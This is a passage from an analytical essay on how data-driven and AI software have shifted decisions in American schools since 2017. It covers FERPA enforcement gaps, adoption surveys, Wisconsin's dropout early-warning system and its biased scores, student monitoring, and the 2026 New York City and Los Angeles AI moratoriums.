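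Another proposal is to make vendors liable under FERPA. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Making EdTech Companies Liable Under FERPA* explains that schools now bear full responsibility for ensuring that their vendors follow the law. Vendors do face one more direct sanction. Zeide notes that the department can bar a school from giving a company access to student data for at least five years if the company breaks FERPA's disclosure rules. Liability would be a stronger incentive, but FERPA mainly governs who sees a record. A vendor could protect its data perfectly and still misjudge thousands of children. To help those children, Congress would also have to require vendors to explain their results or get them right.

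EPIC's *Student Privacy* describes a route that doesn't depend on FERPA. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, filed a complaint against online proctoring firms under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. The complaint targets the vendors directly, but a complaint about a company's practices is a slow way to fix one student's record.

Clarke (2026) uses European law as a model for reform. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest automated decisions, and its Artificial Intelligence Act treats educational AI as high-risk and requires human oversight and an assessment before deployment. The right to contest covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it might cover an automatic rejection by a university but probably not the choice of a video. A school could also argue that the right doesn't apply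 because a teacher clicked "approve".

In spring 2026, Clarke was still contrasting these rules with FERPA, which requires no review of software before a school starts using it. In March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to begin closing the Department of Education, which enforces FERPA. Only Congress can abolish the department, but Tech Policy Press warns that closing it would effectively end FERPA enforcement. Unless another agency took over, the father who thinks his daughter is ready for algebra would have nobody outside the school district to complain to.

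## Has the shift taken place in schools since 2017?

How often parents need to contest software's conclusions depends on how many decisions schools let it make. American schools now use a great deal of software, and most districts are adding AI. Zeide's argument is about who makes the decisions once the software is in the classroom, which is much harder to find out than how much software schools use.

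### What schools have bought

CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) surveyed 607 technology leaders in school systems. Of these, 41% reported that their district was adopting AI platforms for teaching and learning, up from 37% a year earlier, and 70% reported that their district was training teachers to use generative AI.

The 41% figure comes closest to testing Zeide's forecast that data-driven systems were about to spread, but it is a loose test. An AI platform for teaching could be a system that picks each student's next problem or one that helps a teacher write a quiz. A district might also have used an adaptive mathematics product for years without thinking of it as an AI project. Since the survey counts districts, a pilot in one classroom can count as much as a platform every child uses daily.

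Another common figure is that the average district uses about 2,600 digital tools. It comes from LearnPlatform, a product of the software company Instructure that logs which tools students and teachers open. The average was 2,591 in the 2022–23 school year, according to THE Journal's *K–12 Institutions Struggling to Manage More Digital Tools* (2023), and 2,982 in 2024–25, according to eSchool News' *Districts are more selective about edtech tools* (2025).

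The count includes anything that people in the district opened, whether or not the district bought it. Instructure's *The EdTech Top 40* ranks study tools and websites alongside courseware. Individual teachers may be using fewer products. The number of different tools that educators used fell by nearly 20% in 2022–23, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Districts Using More Tech Tools Overall, But Individual Educators Taking Up Fewer*. The district count suggests that no district could carefully examine everything its students use, but it doesn't measure how many teaching decisions the software makes.

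Zeide wrote that schools often adopt technology ad hoc. In the CoSN survey, 24% of technology leaders said their district had no set process for checking whether a new product would work with its other systems. That check is technical, so a product could pass it and still teach badly. The survey also found that 41% of districts required vendors to provide information about the evidence behind a product's design. Only 19% had updated their rules for adopting instructional materials and technology to cover generative AI, a figure that supports Zeide's contrast with textbooks better than anything in her article.

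### Do educators follow the software?

Teachers lose control only to the extent that they or their schools defer to the software. Some of the best long-run evidence on how schools use predictions comes from Wisconsin, where the Department of Public Instruction ran a dropout early-warning system from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system estimated every middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, race and family income. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but didn't require it, so the decisions were what Zeide calls data-informed.

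*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines whether districts looked at the scores. About two-thirds of them logged on at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. The researchers suggest that small rural districts had less use for the system because their teachers already knew the students.

They then tested whether the labels affected graduation. Students who scored just below about 0.755 got a high-risk label, and those just above it got a moderate-risk one. Students this close to the cutoff should otherwise be nearly identical. If schools acted on the label and their help worked, those just below the cutoff should have graduated more often.

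Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students whose scores were within 0.01 of the cutoff for the high-risk label, in districts that used the system. The label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. When they doubled the range of scores, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. The label may have helped somewhat or had no effect.

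Such a result could mean that counselors ignored the label, or that they followed it and offered help that didn't work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state kept no systematic record of what schools did for the students, so even a study of about 215,000 students can't show which explanation is right or how much educators deferred to the label.

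Counselors had good reason not to take the scores literally. The system ranked students fairly well, since nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. But it greatly and unevenly underestimated students' chances. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, even though both groups faced the same risk.

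Practices can differ a lot even within one state. In 2019 a reporter for The Hechinger Report visited schools in Rhode Island that had adopted personalized learning. At Cumberland High School, individual teachers decided when and how to use it. At DelSesto Middle School in Providence, the principal had decided that the whole school would adopt it, and nearly every lesson plan came from a "playlist" in Summit Learning, a free platform that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative helped develop. A physics teacher at another Providence school complained that the screens made it harder to motivate students through his relationships with them.

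Grading with AI is more recent, and many teachers have to decide for themselves how far to trust it. Education Week (2026) reports a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which 58% of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Without guidance, a teacher can reject the software's grade or record it without checking it.

Two randomized trials show that people can still direct learning when a capable AI tutor is available. In Sierra Leone, teachers led students' use of Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools had access to an AI tutor on Khan Academy, an online practice site, but seldom used it, so the tutor could not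 have taken over many decisions. However, students who can ignore an optional tutor may have no choice about using the platform that assigns their practice problems.

### Do monitored students hold back?

In the CoSN survey, 38% of districts used AI tools to monitor student safety and 9% used facial recognition. The share using AI with cameras rose from 26% to 41% in a year. In 2017, Zeide was most concerned about a different kind of monitoring, by the teaching software itself. Her 2025 article covers both kinds. She imagines a student whose school laptop tracks her searches and messages after school hours, while her learning platform records when she rewatches a lecture.

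None of this shows how students react. Half of students worry about being falsely accused of using AI to cheat, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). That fits Zeide's claim that monitoring makes students feel vulnerable, but worried students might still write what they think.

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin argue that calling struggling students "high risk" discourages them. They also report that many students were surprised to learn the early-warning system existed. A system that students have never heard of can't cause them to censor themselves, though the label could still affect how teachers treat them.

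A good test of Zeide's prediction about self-censorship would compare what similar students write, ask and attempt with and without monitoring. The figures on cameras and safety tools can't replace that comparison, so I consider her prediction plausible but unconfirmed.

Evidence from Wisconsin also bears on whether schools need so much data about each student. Perdomo and colleagues built one model with individual records and a simpler one that used only facts about students' schools and districts. They used each model to identify the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk. Of the students identified using individual records, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those identified by the simpler model. Both figures are far below the state average of about 90%, so the researchers argue that the simpler model would direct help just as effectively.

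The simpler model would fail to identify struggling students at good schools. It also works partly because Wisconsin is so segregated, and the researchers warn against assuming the same result in places like New York City. But if a state mainly wants to know where to send money and counselors, it may not need a file on every child's absences and suspensions. An adaptive platform does need data on each student, because it can't use a district's median income to choose a student's next fraction problem.

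### Do poorer schools rely on software more?

The evidence on use points against Zeide's prediction that underserved schools would rely on software while richer schools kept human judgment. RAND, a research organization, found in data from 2023–24 that teachers and principals in higher-poverty schools were less likely to use AI tools than those in lower-poverty schools. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), which surveyed principals nationally on topics such as policies and teacher training, also describes schools' integration of AI as unequal.

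Perdomo and colleagues' figures give little reason to treat Wisconsin's early-warning system as an exception. They write that lower-income districts used it more, but the correlation between a district's median household income and how regularly it logged on was −0.01, practically zero. Larger districts logged on somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.20.

But Zeide's prediction was about reliance, and a school can use less software and still depend on it more. The evidence is more favourable to her on whether teachers are equipped to overrule the software. In fall 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to RAND figures in K-12 Dive. In the poorest schools, 13% of principals reported any guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the richest.

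So poorer schools seem to have less AI and less help in questioning it. If their use catches up before their training does, something like Zeide's two-tier system could follow. The Hechinger Report wrote in 2019 that schools in states such as Louisiana and Mississippi had turned to educational technology to cope with tight budgets. A proper test of the prediction would record how often teachers in rich and poor schools overrule the same product.

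### Vendors, budgets and school boards

Boninger, Molnar and Saldaña (2019), in *Personalized Learning and the Digital Privatization of Curriculum and Teaching*, agree with Zeide that software moves control over teaching "to vendors and programmers". They also say philanthropists played a large role. In their account, the Gates Foundation did more than anyone to promote personalized learning, and in 2014 it paid a group of organizations to write a working definition of it. Because their evidence is largely history and what the products are designed to do, it shows how vendors could take control but not how often teachers let them.

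*This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024) offers a different explanation, in which money is the main driver. It draws on interviews with 33 people at Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, Canada, between May and August 2023. Over the previous decade, public money had fallen from 54% to 32% of funding for Ontario's colleges, and the province had frozen tuition for domestic students. The college used algorithms to predict enrollment, and therefore revenue, and to identify at-risk students so that it could ration its support. A vice president said the college was "still responsible for turning a profit" that it could reinvest.

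McConvey and Guha conclude that the algorithms increased the institution's power over its students. This worry differs from Zeide's and is closer to her example of the university president. But the study covers only one college, where algorithms still had limited uses, and just four of the 33 participants were students. McConvey also works there, which probably helped with access but may have affected what colleagues were willing to say.

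The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage of money may explain why a school buys software, while Zeide describes what happens to decisions afterwards. But the Canadian case shows that students can lose power without a vendor gaining much of it. The same can be seen in Wisconsin, where a state agency ran the early-warning system and chose the cut-off between risk labels. In Rhode Island, personalized learning stopped every year while schools prepared for the state exam, which suggests that the state still had more influence than the software over what counted as success.

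Public authorities can also take decisions back. On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles restricted access for all its students for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews how schools should use the technology, according to K-12 Dive. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after taking a course in digital citizenship.

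*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that both policies grew out of parents' concerns about technology in schools. This is some evidence against Zeide's expectation that families would struggle to influence decisions once vendors were involved. Thousands of parents can still put pressure on a mayor or a school board, even if one parent might get nowhere with a vendor.

The bans may matter less than they seem to. Klein reports that they will be very difficult to enforce because so many digital tools now include AI. Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* recounts that both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022, but those bans didn't last. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* notes that teachers, unlike students, can still use AI.

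The bans also largely don't cover the software Zeide wrote about. New York City Public Schools says its AI restrictions apply specifically to generative AI, so an older adaptive platform could stay in use within the city's new limits on screen time. The districts have shown that they can reject a technology that worries parents, but not yet that they will examine the less visible decisions inside products they already use.

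### What has dated

The discussion of blockchain transcripts is the most dated part of the article. They have not become the normal way to record what American students learn, and Zeide's fear of public permanent records now looks like a product of the enthusiasm for blockchain in 2017. Her broader worry about permanence still applies, because a vendor can keep a student's mistakes for decades in an ordinary database.

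Zeide also expected software to choose what students see next, but with a chatbot the student chooses the question and can ask for an explanation or a complete essay. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that as many as 84% of high school students relied on AI for some of their schoolwork by the middle of 2025. Much of this shift bypasses the teacher without any school deciding to outsource anything. The chatbot's company still influences what kind of help students get, but it doesn't need a contract with their school.

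Zeide's claim that software could not capture "soft" skills such as teamwork was explicitly about 2017, and it no longer holds in that form. Given a transcript of four students planning an experiment, a current language model can assess whether they listened to one another, shared the work and dealt with a disagreement. Its assessments may be unfair, or may not predict how well the students will work together next year, but a school can no longer assume that teamwork will go unrecorded because software can't assess it.

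This change also gives schools a chance to regain some control. A teacher can write her own description of good teamwork and ask a general-purpose model to apply it, whereas the vendor of an adaptive platform usually supplies the competency map. In the CoSN survey, 22% of districts were developing custom AI tools, up from 15% in 2025. These districts would still depend on the company behind the model. If the company releases a new version during the school year, the same discussion could get a different mark in March than in October, even if the teacher's instructions stay the same.
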